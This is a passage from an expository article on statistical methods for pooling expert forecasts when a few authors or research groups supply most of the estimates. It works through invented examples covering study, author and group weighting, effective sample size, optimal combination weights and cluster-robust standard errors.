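# Author concentration and weighting in meta-analyses of expert forecasts

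## What a meta-analysis of forecasts pools, and how a few authors come to dominate it

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies of one question into a single figure, usually an average with a margin of error. Gene Glass coined the term in 1976, and the method spread through psychology, medicine, ecology and economics. Some researchers also apply it to expert forecasts, averaging published predictions of when something will happen, how probable it is or what it will cost.

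Forecasts in a collection are often not independent evidence, though the usual calculation treats them as if they were. Few people publish predictions on a specialised question, some publish far more than others, and many work together. If one author supplies six of ten predictions, the average lies near that author's opinion. The margin of error is also too narrow, because six repetitions of one opinion count as six observations. *Author concentration* is the degree to which a few authors supply most of the numbers in a collection.

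### Estimates and weights

An *estimate* is one reported number, such as a forecast year, a probability or a cost. A *study* is the paper, report, survey or public statement that contains it, and one study may contain hundreds of estimates. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, divide a meta-analysis into four steps. The analyst chooses a common measure, expresses each study's result in it, averages the results, and then calculates a confidence interval or runs a significance test for the average.

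Choosing a common measure for forecasts is difficult because they do not all predict the same event. Predictions about advanced AI, for example, come from surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power, and they differ in what they count as advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites two results from one large survey of experts. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging the two dates would not give a forecast of either event.

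Once the numbers do refer to the same thing, the analyst takes a weighted average. If y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₖ are the estimates and w₁ to wₖ are their weights, then

pooled estimate = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

An estimate's weight determines how much it influences the pooled result. An estimate with weight 2 counts as much as two identical estimates with weight 1. Statisticians normally set each weight to 1 divided by the estimate's sampling variance, so a trial with ten thousand patients outweighs a similar trial with fifty. If the estimates' errors are independent, the variance of the pooled result is then 1 divided by the sum of the weights. Each added estimate increases that sum and narrows the calculated margin of error, even if the estimate adds no new information.

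A single forecast, such as "2045", has no sampling variance because it wasn't drawn from a sample. The median of a survey does have one, but it measures how much the result might have differed with other respondents, not how wrong they could all be about the future. Without variances, the natural default is to weight every forecast equally, which makes an author's influence proportional to the number of forecasts they contribute. Weights can be nearly equal even when variances are available. The common random-effects model adds the variance between studies to each estimate's own variance, and if the studies disagree strongly, this shared term is much larger than the individual variances.

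### Estimates, studies, authors and groups

Estimates are nested, with several estimates in one study, several studies by the same author, and several authors in one research group. Rieck, Mupepele and Dormann (2026) give reasons in *Authorship network bias in meta-analysis* why results from the same people may be similar. Researchers inherit methods, traditions and schools of thought. Laboratory heads and supervisors influence them, and their prior beliefs affect everything from the choice of topic to the interpretation of the results.

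The resemblance between estimates from the same paper is well documented. Peacor, Song and their co-authors (2025) re-ran 14 ecological meta-analyses that had ignored which paper each estimate came from, and found a statistically significant paper effect in 12 of them.

Groups are harder to define than papers. Two papers may share two authors out of five, which makes them the work of neither one team nor two separate ones. An analyst who wants groups has to draw the boundaries, typically from a map of who has written with whom. An *author cluster* is a set of authors with joint papers whom the analyst treats as one group. Rieck and colleagues prefer to measure the degree of overlap between papers. They also point out that a map of the papers in one meta-analysis omits collaborations elsewhere, as well as mentoring, supervision and funding review.

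### Routes to concentration

Sensitivity runs are the quickest way to fill a collection with estimates. A modeller changes one assumption at a time and reports all the results in the same paper. Cheap computing and long online appendices have made this routine. *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (Tol, 2024) lists 14,884 estimates of the economic damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon, and 5,511 of them come from 27 papers of a single year. Each run shows how a model responds to a change in its inputs, but does not add another expert to the collection.

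A team can also publish paper after paper from one model. The clearest documented case concerns emissions scenarios, which are computer-modelled paths for the world's energy use and emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws on a database to which modelling teams submit scenarios voluntarily. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues) describes this as an ensemble of opportunity, meaning an undesigned collection of whatever researchers happened to produce. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) examined the 1,202 scenarios behind the IPCC's most recent findings. Four models had produced two-thirds of them, and almost half came from one study. Of the 97 scenarios that limit warming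 to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, 41 came from a single model, REMIND. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the USA dominate this kind of modelling.

Public statements accumulate even faster, since a person can repeat the same date in an interview, an essay and a podcast without a referee checking for novelty. A collector who counts statements will record that date three times. Other kinds of public claims accumulate in the same way. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, counted 28 strong claims in its legal governance category. One author made 46% of them and five authors made 86%. The study's standard errors did not account for this concentration, and it acknowledges that the true uncertainty is plausibly larger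 than they indicate.

Co-authors who share a method are the hardest to spot, because two people who built a model together and now publish separately look like separate sources in a list of names. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* includes a warning that dominant research groups can produce most of the evidence on a question, reducing the diversity of methods behind it. The problem may extend to a whole field. Sarma and colleagues judge that forecasting of artificial general intelligence relies heavily on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge assumptions that current forecasters share.

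### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of all estimates that come from the top few authors. Moltbook's 46% and 86% are top-one and top-five shares, respectively. Such a share is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining estimates are divided. If the top author made 60% of the estimates, the other 40% might come from one person or from forty.

The *effective number of authors* takes in the whole distribution. The analyst computes each author's share of the estimates, squares the shares, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total:

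effective number of authors = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The result is n when n authors have equal output, and 1 when one author wrote everything. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two estimates, picked at random with replacement, come from the same author. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Political scientists use its inverse to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament. The shares must add up to 1, so the analyst should split credit for joint papers among the co-authors.

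Beath and colleagues applied the index to the IPCC scenarios. When they gave less weight to scenarios that closely resembled others, the index for the 1.5 °C scenarios fell by 8 to 9% for models and by 11% for the projects in which teams had run the models. They caution that a more balanced collection can still be biased, because weighting cannot fill gaps in what researchers have chosen to study. The index is also limited for pooling forecasts because it accounts for who supplied the numbers but not how closely the numbers agree, and the amount of information in a collection depends on both.

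### Ten forecasts and four averages

Ten invented forecasts show the effect of these choices. Each predicts the year in which some technology will arrive. Author A gives 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2030 in one paper, 2031 in a second and 2032 in a third. Author B gives 2045 and 2047 in one paper. Author C gives 2050 in one paper, and Author D gives 2061 in another.

The four authors' shares of the forecasts are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these shares add up to 0.42, so the effective number of authors is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. The collection is about as concentrated as if 2.4 people had written equal shares of it.

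If every estimate has the same weight, the mean is 2038.9. No forecast in the collection lies within six years of it.

*Study weighting* gives each study the same total weight and divides it among that study's estimates. A's first paper then counts once, at its mean of 2030.75. The six papers' values are 2030.75, 2031, 2032, 2046, 2050 and 2061, and their mean is 2041.8. The sensitivity runs no longer add weight, but A's repeated papers still do, so A has half the total weight.

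Under *author weighting* each person counts once. The four personal means are 2031, 2046, 2050 and 2061, and their average is 2047.

Now suppose A and B trained in the same laboratory and use the same model, so the analyst treats them as one group. The average of their two personal means is 2038.5. Averaging that with C's 2050 and D's 2061 gives 2049.8.

| Equal weight for each | A's share | B's share | C's share | D's share | Mean | Median |
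|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2038.9 | 2032 |
| Study | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 2041.8 | 2039 |
| Author | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2047.0 | 2048 |
| Group (A with B) | 17% | 17% | 33% | 33% | 2049.8 | 2050 |

The mean moves by 11 years and the median by 18, although no forecast has changed. The median here is the middle value of the estimates, study means, author means or group means. It offers no protection against a prolific author. Analysts often prefer it because one extreme forecast cannot move it far, but once one person has made more than half of the estimates, the median must fall within that person's range, as it does here. The standard error of the mean is 3.5 years if the ten forecasts are treated as independent, and 6.2 years if it is calculated from the four author means.

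The results rise steadily down the table only because, in this example, A is both the most prolific author and the one with the earliest dates, so each step that reduces A's share makes the result later. If C and D had shared a laboratory instead of A and B, group weighting would have produced 2044.2, which is earlier than the result of author weighting. The method of averaging within a group also matters. An analyst who averaged the eight forecasts of A and B directly, without first taking a mean for each person, would get 2048.6 for the collection instead of 2049.8.

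### What each weighting answers

The four averages are all valid, but they measure different things. Weighting every estimate equally gives the average published estimate, and weighting by study gives the average paper's result. Weighting by author gives the average forecast among people who publish forecasts. Weighting by research group gives the average group's forecast, which comes closest to counting separate lines of thought if the analyst has defined the groups well.

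None of them is automatically the best guess at when the technology will arrive. Using the author-weighted 2047 that way assumes that A's six numbers rest on no better evidence than D's single one. That may be wrong, since A may have written three papers because A knows the subject best, and D may have been guessing. A drawback of group weighting is that it gives less weight to anyone with a close collaborator, including two experts who reached the same view separately and only then began to work together. Climate scientists face the same difficulty when they average computer models. They commonly weight every model equally, but *From Many to One* (2021) reports the argument that teams with similar methods are not fully independent and should each count for less.

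Sognnaes and Peters argue that counting every scenario equally is easy but not neutral, and in the IPCC database the choice of weights has changed a published figure. The median year in which the 1.5 °C scenarios reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions is 2098 if each scenario has equal weight. They found that it becomes 2085 if each study has equal weight, and falls after 2100 if each model does. The two corrections move the median in opposite directions partly because the dominant study and the dominant model lie on opposite sides of it.

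The parallel with forecasts is imperfect. Scenarios are not predictions, and two of them may differ because their makers asked different questions, whereas two differing forecasts of the same event disagree. But Sognnaes and Peters also identify a difficulty that applies just as much to forecasts. Pollsters can correct an unrepresentative sample because they know the makeup of the population, including its mix of ages and regions. Nobody has settled what the population of scenarios is. It could be every published scenario, or every plausible one, including those that no team has modelled. An analyst of forecasts likewise has to decide whether the population is the people who have published a date, all the experts who could have given one, or the distinct arguments that lead to different dates.

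## Theory: how much information dependent estimates carry

A prolific author can shift the average of a pooled forecast and make its margin of error too narrow, but either can happen without the other. If author A's six dates in the invented example had fallen in the middle of everyone else's, the mean would hardly have moved, but the standard error would still have been too small. The standard error would also be too small if forty authors each published one forecast from a shared model, because every forecast would share the model's error even though no author dominated the collection. An analyst may instead allow for A's repetition in the margin of error but still weight every estimate equally, which gives a realistic margin around a mean that is shifted towards A's estimates. New weights can correct that shift, but the margin of error depends on how strongly the estimates tend to err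 in the same direction, which is what *dependence* means here.

### The effective number of estimates

Take n estimates of one quantity. Each has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have correlation r. The error of their average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances of σ² each, plus a covariance of rσ² for every ordered pair, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing by n² gives

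variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If r is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to σ²/n. The formula can also be written as rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. Adding estimates shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change rσ², which comes from the error all the estimates share.

A set of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the *effective number of estimates*, the number of independent estimates that would carry as much information as the dependent ones in hand:

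effective number of estimates = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Correlation r | 5 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and any number of them carry less than two independent ones would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence for a decision maker who consults several experts with normally distributed errors. They described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". The benefit of adding experts also falls quickly. At the same correlation, the second expert lowers the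 variance of the average by a quarter of a single expert's error variance, and the tenth lowers it by about half a percent of that variance.

In any real collection, some pairs of forecasts are more correlated than others. Two forecasts by one author, for example, usually resemble each other more than two by different authors. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the formula still gives the exact variance of a simple average if σ² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by σ².

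To apply their result to the ten invented forecasts, suppose that errors correlate at 0.8 within an author and at 0.2 between authors. Sixteen of the 45 pairs of forecasts share an author, so the average correlation is 0.41 and the ten forecasts are worth 2.1 independent ones. If each author's errors were perfectly correlated and different authors' errors were unrelated, the number would be 2.4, the same as the effective number of authors calculated from their squared shares. The concentration index is therefore a special case of the effective number of estimates that relies on these two assumptions.

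An analyst who ignores dependence can greatly understate the uncertainty. In *A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects*, Han, Sul and colleagues (2013) simulated meta-analyses of ten genetic studies in which no real effect existed. The standard test should have had a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate was 52% when the studies correlated at 0.9.

In those simulations the variance of each study was known. The problem is worse for forecasts, because the analyst normally has to infer their variance from their spread. A shared error shifts every forecast by the same amount and doesn't change the spread, so the expected sample variance is only (1 − r)σ². For ten forecasts with r at 0.5, the usual calculation gives the mean a variance of 0.05σ² when the true value is 0.55σ², which makes the standard error too small by a factor of 3.3.

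### Correlations among professional forecasters

Economists can measure r directly because they have decades of forecasts and outcomes. Diebold and his co-authors used data from 1968 to 2023 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel of about 40 people run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They estimated that forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 for US output growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, a panel of 40 then carries as much information as about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.5 to 1.7 for inflation. Averaging five inflation forecasts for the next quarter reduced the mean squared error to 66% of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen reduced it only to 61%.

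These economists' errors would correlate even if each had reasoned in complete isolation. As Elliott (2011) points out in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, a shock nobody could have foreseen enters every forecaster's error. Measured correlations therefore reflect both the habits and sources that forecasters share and the surprises that affect them all. Recruiting more varied forecasters can reduce only the part that comes from shared habits and sources, but the margin of error has to cover both.

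### The best weights, and why equal weights survive

If the analyst knows how accurate the experts are and how their errors correlate, the best weights follow by calculation. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a model that merges several experts' probability distributions into one and allows for their dependence. In the normal case, each expert's central estimate is the true value plus an error. A covariance matrix Σ lists the variances of these errors on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. If the analyst brings no prior opinion, the merged distribution centres on a weighted average of the estimates, with weights

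w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The variance of the merged distribution is 1 / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). John Bates and Clive Granger had reached the same weights in 1969 by asking which combination of unbiased forecasts has the smallest variance. Winkler found the merged distribution quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

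For two forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂², the weight on forecast 1 is

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

and forecast 2 gets the rest. This weight turns negative when r exceeds σ₂/σ₁, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain. Say expert 1 forecasts 2060 with a typical error of ten years, expert 2 forecasts 2050 with a typical error of five, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The weights are −1/3 and 4/3, and the combined forecast is 2046.7, earlier than either expert's date.

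This counterintuitive result makes sense because the two experts tend to miss on the same side, and expert 1 tends to miss by more. When expert 1 gives the later date, both dates are probably too late, and the gap between them indicates by how much. The combination is only modestly better than expert 2 alone, with a typical error of 4.5 years instead of 5.

The weights are also very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. If the typical errors of forecasts 1 and 2 are 5.5 and 5 years and the correlation is 0.95, forecast 1 gets a weight of −38%. If the two typical errors are swapped, its weight becomes 138%. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results when forecasts are near-duplicates, as they are in a collection dominated by a few research groups.

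In practice, analysts have to estimate Σ from past errors, which for twenty forecasters means estimating 20 variances and 190 correlations. Elliott tested how this estimation affects accuracy, using forecasts of US output from 9,015 groups of three forecasters. For each group, Elliott computed the best weights from the first two-thirds of its record and applied them to the final third. The simple average did better in more than half of the groups. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) likewise report in their review, *Aggregating predictions from experts*, that advanced methods improve only marginally on equal weights.

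Elliott also shows that equal weights are exactly optimal in theory whenever the rows of Σ have equal sums, as they do if all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal. When the sums are nearly equal, better weights gain little, and estimation error can easily outweigh that gain. Other weights can still do better when the record is long. Radchenko and colleagues limited how far a weight could fall, chose the limit from the data, and improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters.

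This does not justify giving every published estimate equal weight. Each forecaster in Elliott's groups contributes one forecast per quarter, so an equal average of those forecasts is also an average over people. When one author contributes six near-identical dates and others contribute one each, the rows of Σ have very unequal sums. When all the forecasts concern a single event that has not yet happened, there are no past errors from which to estimate the correlations, so the analyst must judge them from what is known about where the forecasts came from.

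### Shared data, shared models, shared beliefs and copying

The effective-number formula uses only the value of r, regardless of its cause. The cause still matters because it determines whether an analyst can find the dependence and what to do about it.

Shared data is the easiest kind of dependence to handle, because analysts can calculate the correlation from the sample sizes and the overlap. If two experts each average 100 observations and have 50 of them in common, their errors correlate at 0.5. Han and colleagues calculated the correlation for a project that compared patients with seven diseases against a single pool of healthy people. The shared pool alone made the results for any two diseases correlate at about 0.4. With this correlation, an analyst can adjust the variances and then proceed as if the studies were independent.

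If a model leaves out something important, every estimate made with it shares the resulting error, whoever runs it and whatever inputs they choose. Running the model with more inputs neither corrects the error nor reveals the omission. Methods sections usually name the model, so an analyst can group estimates by model as well as by author.

Shared beliefs are harder to detect than shared data or models. Two people may use different data and models but still share a view of what is plausible, which guides their choice of assumptions. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) derive the correlation between two judges from five quantities. Some describe the environment, such as the cues available to both judges, and others describe the judges themselves. An analyst can list the public evidence two forecasters had, but finding out whether they interpret it alike is much harder,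 and co-authorship is only a rough guide.

Copying differs from all of these because the second forecast may add no new judgement. If one expert's number is another's plus random noise, the formula for two forecasts gives the copy zero weight, however many people repeat it. Partial copying is more common. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober et al., 2014) cites experiments in which people who saw others' predictions gave more strongly correlated predictions, and the group could become less accurate. But if people copy the best-informed forecaster, the average moves towards a better number even as the effective number of estimates falls.

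The ceiling of 1/r applies to the variance of an average, but a majority vote can be more accurate than that ceiling suggests. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents who, with some fixed probability, all copy one common answer and otherwise answer independently. If that probability is 0.3, the correlation is also 0.3 and the effective number cannot exceed 3.3. Suppose each of a thousand agents is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 60% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, which is 88% of the time overall. A majority of three independent voters would be right only 65% of the time. A meta-analysis that averages dates or costs doesn't get this benefit, but one that tests whether most experts expect an event might.

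### When a prolific author deserves more weight

Author weighting is optimal if an author's further estimates add nothing to the first, and if all authors are equally accurate and equally dependent on one another. Either condition may fail if a prolific author knows more than the others.

Winkler's weights give an author more weight when their repeated estimates add information. Suppose the same ten forecasts are equally accurate and different authors' errors correlate at 0.2. If each author's own errors are perfectly correlated, A's six forecasts together should get 25% of the total weight, the same as any other author's. A's share should rise to 29% if those errors correlate at 0.8, and to 43% at 0.4. At 0.2, A's forecasts are no more alike than forecasts by different authors, and A should get 60%, the same as if every estimate counted equally. Weighting authors equally and weighting estimates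 equally are thus the two ends of one scale, and multilevel models try to estimate from the data where a collection falls on it.

Sensitivity runs from one paper belong near the 25% end, while forecasts based on separate bodies of evidence belong higher up. But when an author revises a date every year as evidence accumulates, the newest forecast already reflects the evidence behind the older ones, so the analyst would do better to keep only that forecast than to average or count them all.

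An author's accuracy matters more than how many estimates they contributed. Suppose now that each of the four authors has a single opinion and that their errors are independent, but A's typical error is half the size of the others'. The best weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance, so A should get four times the weight of each other author, or 57% of the total. Weighting every estimate equally gives A 60%, which happens to be close. Weighting authors equally gives A 25% and discards about 30% of the available precision. In this example, weighting estimates equally is more precise than weighting authors equally whenever A's typical error is less than about two-thirds of the others'.

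Elliott found that the error variances of professional economic forecasters were mostly similar, so a gap that large looks unlikely among them. Elliott suggests that people who forecast badly probably stop taking part. A long record is then a sign of competence, but everyone who remains is competent, so there are few large differences in accuracy for weights to exploit. This selection depends on outcomes that arrive every quarter, and nothing comparable removes an author whose predictions concern 2060. Such an author's output may reflect knowledge, but it may equally reflect a large laboratory, cheap computing or strong conviction. If it reflects conviction, the number of forecasts an author makes would be correlated with what the author predicts. Performance weighting avoids inferring accuracy from output, because it sets weights by measured accuracy on questions with known answers.

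A school of forecasters should not keep gaining weight as it adds forecasts, even if its members are real experts. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* analyses groups that mix types of forecasters, where members of each type are equally accurate and their errors are more correlated with each other than with those of other types. In a small group, the most accurate type should form the majority. In a large one, the type whose members' errors are least correlated with each other should dominate, because averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones. In a meta-analysis, the best laboratory's first few forecasts may therefore add more information than anyone else's, but its fortieth adds less than the first forecast from a mediocre outsider.

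### Agreement between forecasts

Close agreement among experts does not by itself show that their forecasts are accurate or that they result from groupthink. For example, if ten experts work independently and have a typical error of five years, their dates will scatter with a standard deviation of about five years. If ten other experts have a typical error of ten years and their errors correlate at 0.75, their dates will also scatter by about five years, because the variance of the scatter is (1 − r)σ², where r is the correlation and σ is the typical error. But the standard error of the mean is 1.6 years for the independent group and 8.8 years for the correlated group.

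Competent people who study the same question should give similar answers, so a tight cluster of estimates doesn't prove that they are dependent. Widely scattered estimates may also be dependent, because forecasters who disagree about much else may still share one large error. Elliott notes that economic forecasts tend to lie closer to each other than to the eventual outcome.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a unanimous judgment carries. Nine language models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The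 panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous, compared with 72% overall. Agreement therefore carried information, but unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli needed the correct answers to calculate how much the correlated errors reduced the value of agreement.

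## Methods of correction, from equal study weights to multilevel models

An analyst can correct for author concentration by deleting or reweighting estimates, which changes the pooled value. Cluster-robust standard errors widen the margin of error without changing the pooled value. Multilevel models and generalized weights change both, but they require the analyst to work out how closely the forecasts are related.

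### Keeping one estimate per author

The simplest remedy is to use one number for each author (or each study) and average those numbers as if they were independent. The analyst can use the author's latest forecast, the one the author prefers, or the average of all the author's forecasts.

Taking the latest forecast works well for an author who revises a single date as evidence arrives. It works poorly when the latest paper addresses a narrower question, and it can't be applied to author B in the invented example, whose forecasts of 2045 and 2047 appeared together. Taking the preferred forecast works only if the author named one. Irsova, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2023) warn in *Meta-Analysis of Social Science Research*, a guide for economists, that a single representative estimate is often hard to identify, which leaves the analyst to choose. The choice hardly matters with the ten forecasts,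 because the lowest possible picks for A and B give a four-author mean of 2046.5 and the highest give 2047.5. But if one author's scenarios ran from 2035 to 2080, the analyst's choice among them could move such a mean by 11 years.

Averaging an author's forecasts removes that choice, but the analyst must still decide how much weight to give the average. Giving an average of m forecasts the same weight as one forecast assumes that the author's errors are perfectly correlated, and giving it m times the weight assumes that they are uncorrelated.

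Pustejovsky and Chen (2024) showed in *Equivalencies Between Ad Hoc Strategies and Multivariate Models for Meta-Analysis* that pooling study averages is mathematically equivalent to fitting certain models to the individual estimates, so averaging is less crude than it looks. However, it discards the spread of each author's forecasts, which the analyst needs to estimate the correlation between forecasts by the same author.

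### Equal weight for each study

Study weighting keeps every estimate but gives each of the m estimates in a study a weight of 1/m. The method assumes that further estimates from the same study add no information and that separate studies are independent.

Giving equal weight to each study instead of each estimate can reverse a conclusion. In a 1997 review of research on class size, the economist Eric Hanushek weighted every estimate equally and found no systematic relation between school resources and pupils' achievement. Krueger, in *Economic Considerations and Class Size*, pointed out that the 277 estimates came from only 59 studies, and that a few studies had supplied more than half of the estimates, often by dividing one sample into several small subsamples. He found a systematic relation when he weighted the studies equally.

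Krueger argued that the number of estimates in a study is unlikely to reflect its quality. Hanushek replied in *Evidence, Politics, and the Class Size Debate* that the new weights gave too much influence to low-quality and biased estimates. Both could be right, because equal study weights remove the extra weight a study gains by dividing its sample, but they also raise the influence of every study with a single estimate, including the weak ones.

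Study weighting does little to reduce a prolific author's influence because it counts papers. In the invented example, A keeps half the weight. If A had published all six forecasts as separate papers, study weighting would give A two-thirds of the weight, more than the 60% A has when every estimate counts equally, and the mean would fall from 2041.8 to 2038.1. The method corrects for papers that contain many forecasts, but it favours authors who spread their forecasts across many papers.

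### Equal weight for each author

Author weighting applies the same 1/m rule to all of an author's forecasts, whichever papers they appeared in, and gives 2047.0 in the example.

Joint papers complicate the calculation. Suppose A had co-written the paper that contains C's forecast of 2050. The analyst could count that forecast under both names, which gives 2047.7, or merge A and C into one author cluster and average their seven forecasts, which gives 2046.9. Merging all co-authors can leave no independent groups to average. If A has written with C, C with D, and D with B, everyone ends up in one cluster.

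Because every author counts the same, a forecast made in passing in an interview gets as much weight as one based on a decade of modelling. Ten former students of one laboratory who publish separately also count as ten sources, unless the analyst knows the field well enough to group them.

### Leaving out one author at a time

An analyst can test how much the result depends on each author by removing all of that author's estimates, recalculating the pooled value, restoring the estimates and moving on to the next author. If an author has a share s of the total weight, removing that author moves the pooled value by

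shift = [s / (1 − s)] × (pooled value − author's mean).

When all ten forecasts have equal weight, removing A moves the mean 11.9 years later, to 2050.8. Removing B, C or D instead moves it 1.2 to 2.5 years earlier.

Leaving out one *estimate* at a time would miss the problem. Removing any one of A's forecasts moves the mean by a year at most, because five near-copies remain, while removing D's only forecast moves it by 2.5 years. The test would identify D as the influential source, and an analyst who then deleted D as an outlier would get a mean of 2036.4, even closer to A's view. Irsova and colleagues recommend DFBETA, which measures how far a result moves when the analyst drops one data point, and say that a few influential findings should not drive the result unless the analyst can justify their prominence. For a collection of forecasts, the analyst should run such a test by dropping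 all of one author's forecasts at a time.

This test can miss influence that two authors share. If a colleague of A's had also published six forecasts near 2031, removing either of them would leave the other's forecasts in place, and neither would look decisive. A large shift also doesn't show that the author is wrong. Under author weighting, removing A still moves the mean by 5.3 years and removing D moves it by 4.7, because they hold the most extreme views in a group of four.

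### Cluster-robust standard errors

The remaining methods deal with the margin of error. A cluster-robust standard error stays valid when estimates within a group are correlated, even if nobody knows how strongly. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson adapted the technique to meta-analysis in 2010 as robust variance estimation. Hedges (2010) presented the version for a simple pooled mean in a lecture, *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*.

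The analyst first computes the pooled mean with whatever weights seem appropriate, then subtracts it from each estimate to get a residual. Within each cluster, the analyst multiplies the residuals by their weights and adds them up. The variance of the pooled mean is the sum of the squared cluster totals, divided by the square of the total weight:

variance = Σⱼ [Σᵢ wᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − ȳ)]² / W².

Here yᵢⱼ is estimate i in cluster j, wᵢⱼ is its weight, ȳ is the pooled mean and W is the sum of all the weights. With k clusters, a common correction multiplies the result by k/(k − 1).

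The method accounts for dependence by adding the residuals in each cluster before squaring the total. A's six forecasts all lie about eight years below the mean, so their residuals add up to −47.4. If the forecasts were independent draws, they would fall on both sides of the mean and their residuals would partly cancel. The totals for B, C and D are 14.2, 11.1 and 22.1. The squares of the four totals add up to 3,060. Dividing by 10² and multiplying by 4/3 gives a variance of 40.8, or a standard error of 6.4 years.

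The ordinary calculation gave a standard error of 3.5 years. With the robust method, the 95% confidence interval widens from 2031–2047 to 2019–2059, but its centre remains 2038.9 because the estimates are still weighted equally. If the analyst weights the authors equally instead and applies the same formula, the result is 2047.0 with a standard error of 6.2 years. Two analysts could therefore use the same robust method, report nearly the same uncertainty and differ by eight years on the central date. The method gives a variance for whichever weights the analyst has chosen, and Hedges notes that it doesn't lead to any obvious choice of weights.

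The formula assumes that clusters are independent, so the choice of cluster matters. Clustering the ten forecasts by paper instead of by author gives a standard error of 4.9 years, because the calculation treats A's three papers as independent evidence. If A and B share a model, even the standard error clustered by author is too small. An error common to all four authors does not appear in the residuals.

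### Weights built into the software

Although the robust standard error is valid with any weights, some weights give a more precise mean than others. Software for robust variance estimation sets them with a *working model*, an approximate description of how the estimates in a cluster are related. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021) review the two original working models in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*. Let τ² be the variance between clusters, ω² the variance within them, s² the sampling variance and m the number of estimates in a cluster. The weight of one estimate is

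correlated effects: 1 / [m(τ² + s²)]

hierarchical effects: 1 / (τ² + ω² + s²).

Forecasts usually have no sampling variance, so s² drops out. The weights in each cluster then add up to 1/τ² under the correlated-effects model, so every cluster has the same total weight. Under the hierarchical-effects model, every estimate has the same weight. When forecasts are clustered by author, choosing a working model therefore means choosing between author weighting and estimate weighting. For the ten forecasts, the correlated-effects model gives 2047.0 and the hierarchical-effects model gives 2038.9.

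Pustejovsky (2022) described the two models in a conference talk as "extreme, polar opposite weighting schemes". The choice between them matters when clusters vary in size and large clusters tend to have higher or lower estimates than small ones. A collection dominated by an author with unusual views meets both conditions. Pustejovsky advised analysts to report how many estimates each study contributed and to consider why that number might be related to the results, for example because of selective reporting or lax inclusion rules.

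Pustejovsky and Tipton merged the two models into one that allows for variation between clusters, variation within them and correlated sampling errors. They estimate the mean as if this model were true, then calculate robust standard errors in case it isn't. An analyst can add a further level for laboratories or research groups. The choice of model doesn't always matter. When Pustejovsky and Tipton re-analysed 117 trials of brief alcohol interventions for young people, which contributed between 1 and 108 estimates each, the combined model gave average effects quite consistent with those of the correlated-effects model.

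### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates from the data where a collection falls between equal weights for estimates and equal weights for authors. It describes forecast i by author j as

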